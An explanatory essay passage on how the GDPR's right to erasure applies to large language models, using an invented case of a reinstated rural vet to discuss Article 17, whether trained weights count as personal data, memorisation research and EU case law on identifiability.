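# What It Means to Erase a Person from a Language Model

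## The right to erasure and what a language model retains about a person

The right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, lets people in the European Union require an organisation to erase personal data about them. It comes from Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. Erasure is simple in a customer database, where the organisation can delete a person's record. It is harder in a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, some of it about private individuals, and the training produces billions of numbers, called weights, which the model uses to generate new text. The weights contain no separate record for each person. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) surveyed the legal and technical work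 on erasure in machine learning in *Models in the dark* and found that developers cannot yet meet many of the GDPR's requirements in practice.

In an invented case, Ana Kovel is one of about a dozen vets in a small rural region of an EU country. Years ago the professional board struck her off the register after a disciplinary hearing, and the local newspaper covered it. The board later reinstated her, and she has practised ever since. A company then trained a chatbot on web text that included the newspaper's coverage.

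Kovel asks the company for erasure. Anyone who types her name into the chatbot now gets a refusal. But a user who asks "which vet in that region was struck off?" still gets an answer, including the year of the hearing, the kind of practice she ran and her later reinstatement. Those details fit only her, and any farmer in the region could supply the name. The block also hurts her, since a farmer who asks for her practice's opening hours gets a refusal.

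### What Article 17 requires

The party that must answer Kovel is the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how the processing of personal data takes place. Here that is the chatbot company. It does not have to erase data merely because she asks. Article 17 requires one of six grounds:

- the data are no longer necessary for the purpose for which the controller collected or used them;
- the person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground;
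- the person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (an objection to direct marketing succeeds without that balancing);
- the processing was unlawful;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service to a child.

Kovel cannot withdraw consent, because she never gave any. Her best grounds for erasure are objection and unlawful processing, and which one is available depends on the company's legal justification for training. Privacy International's *Large language models and data protection*, a 2024 explainer from the campaign group, argues that the only possible justification is the company's "legitimate interest", and that indiscriminate web scraping does not satisfy it. If that is right, the processing was unlawful from the start, but even if it is wrong, Kovel can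 object, and the company must then show grounds that override hers.

The right does not apply to the extent that processing is necessary for one of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; legal claims; or archiving, research and statistics that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair. The *Datenschutzbericht 2018*, the annual report of Austria's data protection authority (the Datenschutzbehörde), gives some everyday examples. A company could keep a job applicant's file for seven months because the applicant might still sue for discrimination. A former employer could keep a record of sick days for seven years because tax and social insurance law required it. A newspaper did not have to delete a reader's comments from the forum under one of its articles, although in that case the authority relied on a national privilege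 for journalism.

So the newspaper that reported Kovel's hearing can probably keep its article, and the veterinary board its file. It is much less clear whether a chatbot company can rely on freedom of information. The discussion below assumes that Kovel has a ground for erasure and that no exception applies to the company, since otherwise the company would have no duty to erase anything and the question of what erasure means would not arise.

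Kovel may also ask for only partial erasure. In another of the Austrian cases, a complainant asked a credit agency to delete part of a record, and the agency deleted all of it. The Datenschutzbehörde held that a person entitled to erasure can choose partial erasure, and that the agency had violated that right by deleting the whole record. The decision applied the older Austrian statute, and an appeal was pending. The name block is fairly similar because it also removes more than Kovel wants removed. She wants the disciplinary story gone but doesn't mind the chatbot giving out her opening hours.

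Under Article 19, the company must also tell everyone with whom it has shared the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that she wants links and copies erased. Both duties are difficult to apply to models because other companies download a model, adapt it with further training and pass it on. Grasshoff and colleagues call the resulting models "models in the dark", because participants in the chain typically know nothing of anyone more than one step away. A developer that published its weights could therefore have to notify people it cannot identify.

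### When a fact is personal data

All of this applies only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The information must relate to a person, and that person must be identified or identifiable.

The leading authority on the first half, "relating to", is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) about an exam script. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times and then asked the accountancy institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld the script, saying it contained no personal data, and the Irish data protection commissioner agreed.

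The court held that information relates to a person when it is linked to that person by its content, purpose or effect. Nowak's exam script had all three links. Its content showed what he knew and how he reasoned, it was collected to judge his fitness for the profession, and its use could affect his chances of entering that profession. The examiner's comments also related to him, for much the same reasons. It did not matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could match the candidate number to a name. The court contrasted an exam with a representative survey, which is meant to obtain information that does not depend on any particular respondent.

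*Nowak* interpreted the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but the test has carried over. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body that issues common guidance on the GDPR, uses the same three links in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 for public consultation. One example is taxi location data. A firm may collect the data only to plan better routes, but they also show which drivers are taking a break, so they relate to the drivers by effect.

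Examples like that one worry some lawyers. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, argued that as sensors and analytics spread, any information is likely to relate to somebody in purpose or effect, so data protection law will end up applying to everything. This worry is fair for borderline material, such as information about houses, firms, relatives and cars, which is common in the text that developers scrape for training. But it does not help the chatbot company, because "A vet in that region was struck off and later reinstated" describes what happened to Kovel. The sentence therefore relates to her by content, the narrowest of the three links, and deleting her name from it does not change that link.

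The second half is whether the person is identified or identifiable. For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently, and a combination of attributes can do that as well as a name can. How likely the identification has to be, and by whom, is a separate question. Kovel is clearly identifiable, because the region has a dozen vets and only one has been struck off.

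EU legislators are revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position would leave the definition of personal data unchanged, and that negotiations with the European Parliament will follow.

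### Where the facts about her sit

Jensen writes in the 2025 lecture slides *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models* that finding personal data in such a system is "not just a text search for a data subject's name". Kovel's story can be in at least five places, and the company has to do something different in each.

1. **The training corpus.** The company's crawler downloaded the newspaper report, perhaps the board's notice, perhaps a forum thread. These are ordinary text files. A search for "Kovel" finds the report but misses the thread in which everyone calls her "the vet who lost her licence". Deleting the files is easy once someone has found them, but it has no effect on a model that has already learned from them.

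2. **The weights.** During training, the software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word of the corpus. If the story appeared often enough, the finished model can reproduce it, though no line of the model contains it. Grasshoff and colleagues stress that a model is not equivalent to its training data. It may have failed to memorise a report that was in the corpus, and it may produce claims about a person that were never there, either by inference or by plain fabrication. The company therefore cannot read off from its files what the model retains about Kovel. It has to examine the model, whatever the answer to the disputed question of whether weights are themselves personal data.

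3. **The output filter.** This is a separate piece of software that checks the user's question or the model's draft answer against a set of rules and substitutes a refusal. It holds little, but not nothing: to block "Ana Kovel" the company has to store "Ana Kovel". To block the question about the struck-off vet as well, it would have to store some description of the story, and the more paraphrases the filter catches, the more it resembles a file on her.

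4. **The chat logs.** Users type things about other people. A client in a dispute with Kovel might paste in a letter that mentions the hearing, and the company may store the conversation. Some companies reuse conversations for further training, and Privacy International notes that the personal data a model regurgitates can come from text that users entered as well as from scraped pages. A fact that the company has removed from the corpus can come back this way.

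5. **Pages that a search tool fetches.** Many chatbots run a web search while answering and add the text of the pages they find to the user's question. The answer about the struck-off vet may then come from the newspaper's live website, with the weights contributing only the wording. Training a new model from scratch would change nothing. The company can exclude the page from its searches, but the page itself belongs to the newspaper.

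An answer from the model's weights can look the same as one from a web page. Kovel can see that something is wrong with an answer, but not which of the two it came from. The company can at least switch off the search tool and ask again to help find out.

### Erasure, anonymisation and suppression

Controllers that receive a request like Kovel's may offer one of three things, but they do not always distinguish between them in their letters to the people concerned.

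| Outcome | What the company does with Kovel's story | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Deletes the files and log entries, and removes what the model learned about her from them | Nothing in the company's hands that relates to her |
| Anonymisation | Reduces the story to something like "boards sometimes reinstate vets" and destroys the means of tracing it back | General content, with an insignificant likelihood in practice of identifying her |
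| Suppression | Stops the system from outputting the story while the weights stay the same | The story, behind a filter |

Kovel got a narrow form of suppression, triggered by one string of letters. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that filters erase nothing, since the data remain in the model, and that people have documented ways around the filters. They doubt that filters can play any vital part in erasure, except perhaps as an emergency measure when every other measure would be disproportionate.

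Suppression can still be useful, and sometimes it is exactly what a person wants. In 2018 a man complained to the Datenschutzbehörde about a search engine that completed his name with unwelcome suggestions. The authority said that whether Article 17 includes a right to have such suggestions suppressed was a new, unanswered question. It dismissed the complaint without answering that question because the man had kept no copy of his request.

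### Whether anonymising counts as erasing

The remaining outcome, anonymisation, is the contested one. Article 17 of the GDPR uses the word "erasure", but the regulation never defines it. Controllers have an interest in reading the term broadly because many would like to keep using data after its original purpose has ended, as Ieviņa (2022) observes in *Erasure and Anonymisation of Personal Data*.

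The best-known decision in their favour was made in Austria on 5 December 2018. According to *Austria*, a note on the case by the law firm DORDA, the data came from an online application for an insurance contract. The applicant later demanded that the company delete everything. The company deleted some of the data and only removed the link to the applicant from the rest. The applicant complained that actual deletion must take priority.

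The Datenschutzbehörde rejected the complaint, and its decision became final. It held that a controller may choose the means of erasure, and that removing the data's connection to a person is in principle one such means, because the GDPR does not apply to data without that connection. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch also sets out a textual argument that erasure need not involve destroying anything, since Article 4(2) of the GDPR lists "erasure" and "destruction" as separate operations. But the authority required that neither the controller nor any third party be able to restore the connection without disproportionate effort.

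datenrecht.ch had reached the same view independently and offers a further argument for it. Anyone may collect anonymous data freely, so it would be contradictory to forbid a controller to keep, in anonymous form, what it could lawfully go out and obtain the next day.

This argument is persuasive about the anonymised data but weaker about the step that produces them, because the data are still personal during that step. *Anonymisierung aus Sicht des Datenschutzes und des Datenschutzrechts* (Pohle and Hölzel, 2020) describes anonymisation as an operation on personal data, and adds that research on the techniques aims in particular to preserve the data's statistical properties, including bias. Anonymisation therefore does not give people what they want if they want an organisation to stop drawing any benefit from their data.

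The EDPB agrees that anonymising is processing and needs a legal basis. It presumes that the basis for the earlier processing also covers anonymisation that is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. But if Kovel seeks erasure because the earlier processing was unlawful, there is no earlier basis to rely on. A defender of the Austrian view can answer that the duty to erase provides the basis, but that is true only if anonymising is a way of erasing, which is the point in dispute.

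Anonymous data can become personal again as re-identification techniques improve and more information becomes available for comparison, whereas deleted data stay deleted if no copy survives. Fox Rothschild's *Austrian Data Protection Authority Weighs In On Erasure By Anonimization*, another law firm's summary, reports the authority's holding that an erasure is not made insufficient just because new technology might one day allow reconstruction. According to the EDPB, once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data count as personal again and the controller is accountable for them. The two positions are compatible, since an erasure can be sufficient when it is carried out and the controller can still acquire new duties years later. But the person who asked for erasure then depends on the controller to notice that the data have become identifiable, and the EDPB describes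 periodic reassessment only as good practice.

Nobody has settled the question for the EU as a whole, and the Austrian decision does not bind authorities elsewhere. The 2026 draft leaves it open. In paragraph 10, the EDPB uses "anonymisation" for any processing that produces anonymous data, whether or not the original survives, so it offers no guidance on provisions that may require erasing the original. Under its definition, the same data can also be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A controller that can still identify the person keeps all its GDPR obligations, so a company could truthfully tell Kovel that it had anonymised her data for its business partners and still be obliged to erase the data it holds about her.

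The name block would fail the Austrian standard because one question to a neighbour restores the connection, and that is not disproportionate effort. A more thorough attempt would be hard to prove. The company in the 2018 case satisfied the authority with several screenshots of its system and a clear account of how it had removed the connection. A screenshot can show that a database field is empty, but a model's weights have no such field. For methods that only approximate the removal of training data from a model, Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify the result.

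## Whether trained weights are personal data

An erasure request applies to a language model's weights only if they hold personal data. If they hold no data about Kovel, the company could delete the newspaper report about her and keep running the model unchanged. Otherwise, it has to change the model or show a lawful reason not to. Regulators disagree about whether weights hold personal data, partly over the law and partly over how a model retains what it learned from text.

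### The argument that a model stores no personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the best-known case for the first view. It concludes that merely storing a language model is not processing of personal data. It also concludes that people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful. Denmark's authority took a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated conclusions.

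HmbBfDI's argument begins with tokens, the fragments that software cuts text into before a model processes it. Tokens are usually shorter than a word, so "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these carries information about a person. The model learns how the fragments relate, for instance that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for "effort". HmbBfDI treats that as a pattern in the German language, not as information about anyone called Müller.

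That is true of the example, which is an easy case. But a model's weights relate each token to the whole passage before it, not only to the adjacent token. If the passage is "the vet in that region who lost her licence was Ana", a high probability for "Kovel" reflects information about one person rather than a general pattern in the language. Single tokens carry no information about her, but neither do the single letters in a text file, and that doesn't make the file anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states in legal terms that information can relate to a person even when its technical encoding hides the relation.

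The EU's highest court has found personal data in IP addresses, exam scripts, vehicle identification numbers and the strings that record a user's advertising consent. HmbBfDI's next premise is that all of these have a direct, targeted association with a particular person, and weights do not. It therefore sees no need to ask how easily anyone could identify people from a model, because in its view the information does not "relate to" anyone. But the test in *Nowak* requires only a link by content, purpose or effect, and the link need not be targeted. If a model can supply the year of Kovel's hearing, there is a link by content. So the premise holds only if the weights retain no such content, which has to be tested by experiment.

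Even when experiments do extract training data, HmbBfDI thinks the extraction may not count as a means of identification. EU case law disregards means that are illegal or take disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks extraction may be both. An attacker needs expertise, and also needs the training data to confirm that an output came from it. Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from a commercial model in 2023 and put the cost at about $200. The authority replies that this sum covers only the queries and leaves out the expertise, the working time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.

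*Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (Pesch, 2025), a law professor's response to a German government consultation, counters that chatbot users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is …". The point about confirmation also applies to a researcher who has to prove that a sentence came from the corpus, but not to a farmer who wonders which local vet lost her licence and only needs the answer. The legal test counts means available to the controller as well as to outsiders, and the chatbot company has the corpus.

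Pesch also reports, on the word of two independent sources, that the authority expressly gave up its view in 2025 at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) confirms that the authority spoke at that hearing and argued, among other things, that people could not have foreseen that their old posts would be used for training. The evidence that the authority gave up its view is second-hand, and the arguments for that view need an answer whether or not the authority still holds it.

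### What models memorise about people

Most of what a model learns in training is general, such as grammar or the fact that disciplinary hearings end in a decision. Memorisation happens when the model assigns a high probability to a particular passage or fact because it was in the corpus. Some memorisation is necessary, since a model that retained no facts could not place the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

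A model may memorise a passage word for word, retain its content in other words, or retain only an association between a person and an attribute. The association matters most for Kovel, because the model can retain the newspaper's story even if no one can extract the original sentences.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data verbatim. For a corpus of ten trillion tokens, even the low estimate amounts to ten billion tokens. Larger models memorise more, and text that recurs often in the corpus is more likely to be memorised.

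Kovel cannot tell from averages like these whether a model retains anything about her. In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tried to measure retention person by person. He built a dataset called WikiMem from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. It covers 243 properties of people, including "occupation", "spouse" and "convicted of". It has more than 5,000 sentence templates for expressing these properties, and 100 sample values per property to serve as false alternatives.

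The measure uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a sentence such as "Jane Doe's profession is biologist". The NLL is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token given the preceding ones, with the sign reversed. It is low when the model assigns the sentence a high probability. Comparing the NLL for "biologist" with the NLLs for 100 false professions shows which profession the model treats as most likely for Jane Doe.

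A raw comparison would mislead, because some professions are likely for anybody and some names suggest a nationality. Staufer therefore gives each candidate value *v* for a person *h* this score:

> [NLL(*g*, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − average of [NLL(*g*, *v*) − NLL(*h′*, *v*)]

Here *g* is a generic subject ("This person"), and *h′* runs over scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe". The formula in the paper has a weight in front of the average, which Staufer sets to 1. With that choice the generic terms cancel, and what remains is simpler:

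> average NLL(*h′*, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)

The score is high when the exact name makes the value more predictable than similar names do. Staufer counts a fact as memorised if a true value scores higher than all the false ones, which would happen by chance about once in a hundred tries.

He tested 15 models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion weights, on 200 people from Wikidata. Half had a strong web presence and half a weak one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. For each person he tested occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship, with 11 wordings of each fact. Three of the models show the spread:

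| Model | Facts memorised, well-known people | Facts memorised, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no fact memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion weights | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Models retain more facts about famous people, as one would expect, but a larger model does not always retain more than a smaller one. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 retained fewer facts about lesser-known people (18.7 per cent) than the 8-billion-parameter version, though the facts that larger models did retain tended to outscore the alternatives by a wider margin. Nearly half of the obscure people left no measurable trace in Mistral Small, while almost all of them left one in LLaMA. Staufer suspects that Mistral Small's developer had filtered or deduplicated the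 training text. Because results vary this much between models, a company cannot answer Kovel by citing research on someone else's model.

These rates use a strict standard, which counts a fact only if all 11 wordings succeed. (The paper also describes the rate as the share of wordings that succeed, which is a slightly different measure.) Under a lenient standard, which requires only one success, Staufer finds rates above 80 per cent for well-known people in the smaller LLaMA model. Chance alone would produce only about 10 per cent if the 11 tries were independent. He suggests that the lenient standard may be closer to the legal one. That seems right for erasure, since a user can rephrase a question as often as she likes.

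The evidence does not closely match Kovel's case. Everyone in the sample has a Wikidata entry, which a country vet probably lacks, and the prompts were all in English. The study shows that models retain plain facts about fairly obscure people, but not how often they retain a single story from a local newspaper.

### A correct guess and a stored fact

HmbBfDI also rightly warns that a model's statement about a person may match the training data by coincidence. A model might guess Kovel's native language correctly from her surname alone. Staufer's scrambled names only partly correct for this, because "Enaj Doe" no longer looks like an English woman's name. The score may therefore partly reflect how the name looks rather than what the model learned about the person, especially for language, gender and citizenship.

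Whether a model guesses or retains what it outputs about a person hardly matters for the output, but it matters a great deal for the weights. A chatbot's statement that Ana Kovel lost her licence is about her wherever it came from, and even the Hamburg paper recognises her rights over it. But if the model guesses from general patterns, the company could delete every document about her, train a new model and get the same guess, because the original weights held no data about her to remove.

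The more specific a correct answer is, the less likely it is to be a guess. Suppose a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the year of Kovel's hearing right, a 1 in 4 chance for her type of practice and a 1 in 5 chance for her reinstatement. If the three are independent, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 400. A model that gets all three right with its search tool switched off has very probably retained the story, but getting only the type of practice right is very weak evidence of retention. Comparing the model with one trained without her data would provide stronger evidence.

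Conversely, a model can retain a fact but garble it. Nolte and colleagues point out that partly wrong details can still identify someone, just as a blurred photograph can. If the chatbot gets the year wrong but the rest right, the farmers will still recognize the person.

### Compressed files, encrypted files and models

Lawyers on both sides compare models to ordinary files. Nolte and colleagues liken training to making a ZIP file, which reduces the data but preserves the essentials. This overstates how much can be recovered from a model, which gives back only a small share of its corpus, while a ZIP file restores every byte of every document. A heavily compressed photograph is a closer comparison, but it loses detail fairly evenly, while a model may lose one newspaper report completely and retain another almost word for word.

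HmbBfDI rejects the comparison with encryption. Encryption maps each plain text to exactly one coded text, so the right key restores the original completely, and no key does that for a model's training data. This is correct, but it shows only that a model is not an encrypted copy of its training data, not that the model stores none of it. That would follow only if storing data required keeping all of it recoverable, yet a flood-damaged archive still stores the few files that remain legible.

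The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person. For example, asking who heads the Swiss data protection authority produces a name, even though the question contains none. On this view, one has to decide for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that identifies a person. For Kovel, that prompt would be "which vet in that region lost her licence?", which a cautious new client might well type.

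The Danish comparison of a model to a statistical report fails for a related reason. As Nolte and colleagues point out, nobody can type a name into a report and get that person's details back. Even a report can expose someone if one of its cells counts only one person, such as a single struck-off vet.

California's Assembly Bill 1008, passed in 2024, amended the state's consumer privacy act to clarify that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including compressed or encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. Under this wording, what matters is what the system can output, so there is no need to decide what goes on inside the weights. A company may also be able to argue that a well-filtered system is no longer capable of outputting personal information. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024)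 reported that summer that the Hamburg paper had intensified an international debate. Any split between the US and EU looks narrower since the EDPB gave its own answer that December.

### The test in Opinion 28/2024

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no and said regulators must decide case by case.

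The opinion first rules out anonymity for models designed to provide personal data about the people in their training data. Examples are a model adapted to mimic one person's voice and a model designed to answer questions about particular people from what it learned in training. General chatbots are hard to classify under this rule because their developers can say they designed them for conversation, but answering "who is" questions about politicians is an ordinary use.

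For other models, the EDPB reasons that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in mathematical form, and that someone may be able to extract it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood that somebody will extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that somebody will obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, which depend on cost, time, available technology and access to the model. A model that anyone can download must therefore withstand more than one that only a few employees use.

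The controller must produce evidence that the model is anonymous, and passing a test proves resistance only to the attacks in that test. If a regulator cannot confirm the claim from the documentation, it may conclude that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Placing this burden on the controller answers the complaint that case-by-case assessment favours companies, which have all the information, but does little to make the assessments more predictable.

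A filter like the block on Kovel's name can make queries less likely to reveal data. It doesn't protect against someone who has the weights, and the opinion requires regulators to consider that kind of direct access too.

The test's weakness for erasure is that one well-memorised person is enough to make a whole model non-anonymous, and any general-purpose model can name a few heads of state. Pesch considers it highly likely or even certain that people can identify some individuals from publicly available general-purpose models. There may therefore be few models whose anonymity is in doubt. But a model can be non-anonymous because of a president and retain nothing about Kovel. Even if the test shows that the GDPR applies to the model, she still has to ask whether the model holds anything about her.

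### Models as personal data in themselves

Nolte and colleagues go further than the board, at least in tone. They argue that language models memorise some personal data and that its format is legally irrelevant, as it is for a JPEG or an MP3. If someone can extract the data in a way that makes identification reasonably likely, the model itself is personal data. Anyone who downloads the model, adapts it or uploads it to a public site is then processing personal data and needs a legal basis.

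To show that the data are really in the weights, the researchers edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They used a method called MEMIT to change the surname it gave for the US president from "Trump" to "Macron". The edited model completed the test sentence with "Macron" and still answered an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower as before, but it answered "Trump" again when they reworded the question about the president.

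The experiment is good evidence that weights can hold a fact about a person. But the person is one of the most written-about in the world, whom the three chose so as not to expose anyone obscure. They say that the argument works for any personal data. The legal part does, but Staufer's figures show that we need to check for each person whether the model has memorised the data.

One can also argue that a model containing personal data is not itself personal data, just as a filing cabinet with Kovel's file in it is not information about Kovel. If every model is personal data as a whole, a student who downloads one takes on legal duties towards millions of strangers, which is the kind of result that worried Purtova. Nolte and colleagues reply that unwelcome consequences are no reason to read the definition narrowly, and logically they are right. For erasure, though, Kovel only needs the model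 to contain data about her, and she gains nothing if the rest of it counts as personal data too.

### The French and UK regulators

France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists signs that a model may have memorised personal data, including names and addresses in the training data, repeated passages, many weights relative to the amount of data, and training without mathematical privacy guarantees. In one example, an organisation that trains a large language model on unmodified web text has to attack its own model to see what personal data can be extracted.

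The CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks. If one succeeds, the developer may stop and treat all the training data as easily extractable, or try harder attacks to find out which data are at risk. Two signs on the CNIL's list conflict in Kovel's case. Models tend to memorise rare data first, and she is the only vet in her region with such a history. But they also tend to memorise repeated data first, and a local story may exist in very few copies.

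The CNIL also says that the use of a system may fall outside the GDPR even when the model inside it is covered, if users cannot access the model and the restrictions on its output withstand attack tests. This could help a business that offers its customers a chatbot built on someone else's model. The model itself would still not be anonymous, and a block on a single name would not withstand the tests.

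In a 2024 consultation, AI developers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, that retraining a model to remove someone's data was impractical and that filters should be enough. The ICO's response that December, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, says that filters may not be sufficient because "they do not actually remove the data from the model". Organisations must be able to act on requests about the trained model as well, if it contains personal data.

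Whether trained weights are personal data is still an open question. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) describes continuing talks with 11 major developers and promises further policy positions. The ICO must also produce a statutory code of practice on AI, but it is unlikely to take effect until 2027, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). In France, the CNIL planned to spend part of 2026 clarifying how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

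### What this means for Kovel's request

The company can learn a lot by asking the model the question about the struck-off vet in many wordings, with the search tool and the filter switched off. If the answers include the year, the practice and the reinstatement, the weights very probably hold data about Kovel, and her request covers them on every view here except Hamburg's original one. Even then, her request may not lead to a new model. Pesch has no doubt that these models are personal data, but thinks a filter could be an adequate response in some individual cases, because removing one person's data may make other people's easier to extract.

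If even a serious attack by someone with direct access to the weights extracts nothing about her, the company can fairly say that it has found none of her personal data in the model. The model may still fall under the GDPR because of other people's data, but her request would then concern the corpus, the logs and whatever the search tool retrieves.

The model might also return the full story but never the name, however persistently anyone prompts it. The company would probably call the story anonymous, but Kovel would answer that everyone within thirty kilometres knows who it is about.

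## How a person can be identified without a name

Whether the nameless story is anonymous depends on who could connect it to Kovel and how much effort that would take.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, sets out the legal test for whether someone is identifiable. The test covers all the means, such as singling out, that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person directly or indirectly. What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors, such as cost, time and the technology available when the processing takes place, and the assessment must also allow for technological developments.

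The EU's Court of Justice applied this kind of test in *Breyer* (2016), a case about dynamic IP addresses. An internet provider assigns a customer a new one each time they go online. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing their visitors' addresses. The government could not identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court ruled that such addresses could be personal data for a website operator that had legal means of obtaining the information needed to identify the visitor.

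The judgment, as quoted by another law firm, Keller and Heckman (2025), also sets a limit. A means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits the identification, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in reality. HmbBfDI relied on this limit when it argued that extracting training data from a model might not count.

*OC v Commission*, the Court of Justice's judgment of 7 March 2024, is much closer to Kovel's situation. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, published a press release about research funding fraud in Greece. OLAF didn't name the scientist it accused, but it gave her sex, nationality and profession, and put the grant at about €1.1 million. It also said that she was young and that her father worked at the university hosting her project. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. The scientist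 sued for damages, and the EU's lower court, the General Court, dismissed her claim because the journalist was, in its view, a specialist who already knew about her and so had not identified her from the press release alone.

The Court of Justice overturned that decision. Indirect identification always involves combining a text with outside information, so the need for such information did not matter. People in her field could recognise her from the details without disproportionate effort. Strangers could find her too, because the funding agency's website described about 70 projects hosted in Greece, and browsing them is not disproportionate when an accusation of fraud gives readers a reason to look. She did not have to prove that anyone had identified her. The fact that the journalist had done so did not settle the matter by itself, since the court still had to ask whether she was identifiable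 by reasonable means.

When the case went back to the General Court, it ordered the Commission to pay her €50,000, according to *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025), a summary from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. The sum covered more than the data protection breach. The case also concerned the presumption of innocence, and eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release* notes that the Court of Justice had faulted the General Court for finding no inaccurate information in one paragraph of the press release.

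A stranger who reads the chatbot's story about the struck-off vet has an easier search than readers of that press release, because there are only a dozen vets to check instead of 70 projects. The story also concerns alleged misconduct, which makes people curious. OLAF wrote its press release for journalists, whereas the chatbot answers anyone who asks, including Kovel's clients.

### Personal for one holder and anonymous for another

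In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, put Banco Popular Español into resolution, the procedure for such banks. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with a code in place of each author's name, and kept the key that matched codes to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

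According to the Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the comments in *EDPS v SRB* were personal data for the SRB, but coded data are not always personal for everyone. Under the full judgment, available on Lexploria, the comments would not be personal data for Deloitte if the firm could not undo the coding and the coding actually prevented it from identifying a comment's author, including by cross-checking against other information.

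In the same ruling, the court held that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to people who have reasonable means of identifying the person. The data are then personal for the recipients and, indirectly, for the controller. A chatbot company might use the ruling to defend deleting the newspaper report but keeping a model that tells the story without the name, on the grounds that nobody on its staff knows who the vet is. Its chatbot would still make Kovel's story available to every farmer in the region.

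The company's position is also weak because it collected the story with Kovel's name in it. The court held that the SRB's duty to tell people about recipients of their data depended on whether the data were personal for the SRB when it collected them. The court ruled only on that duty, but an erasure request is also part of the relationship between a person and a controller.

The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal, from November 2025, would have given the company a better argument. Under one clause, data would not become personal for one party merely because a later recipient can identify the person (PPC Land, *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*, 2026). The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that this contradicted *SRB*. The Council's negotiating position would leave the definition of personal data unchanged.

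### What the 2026 draft guidelines add

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026* update its predecessor's 2014 opinion on anonymisation. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ.

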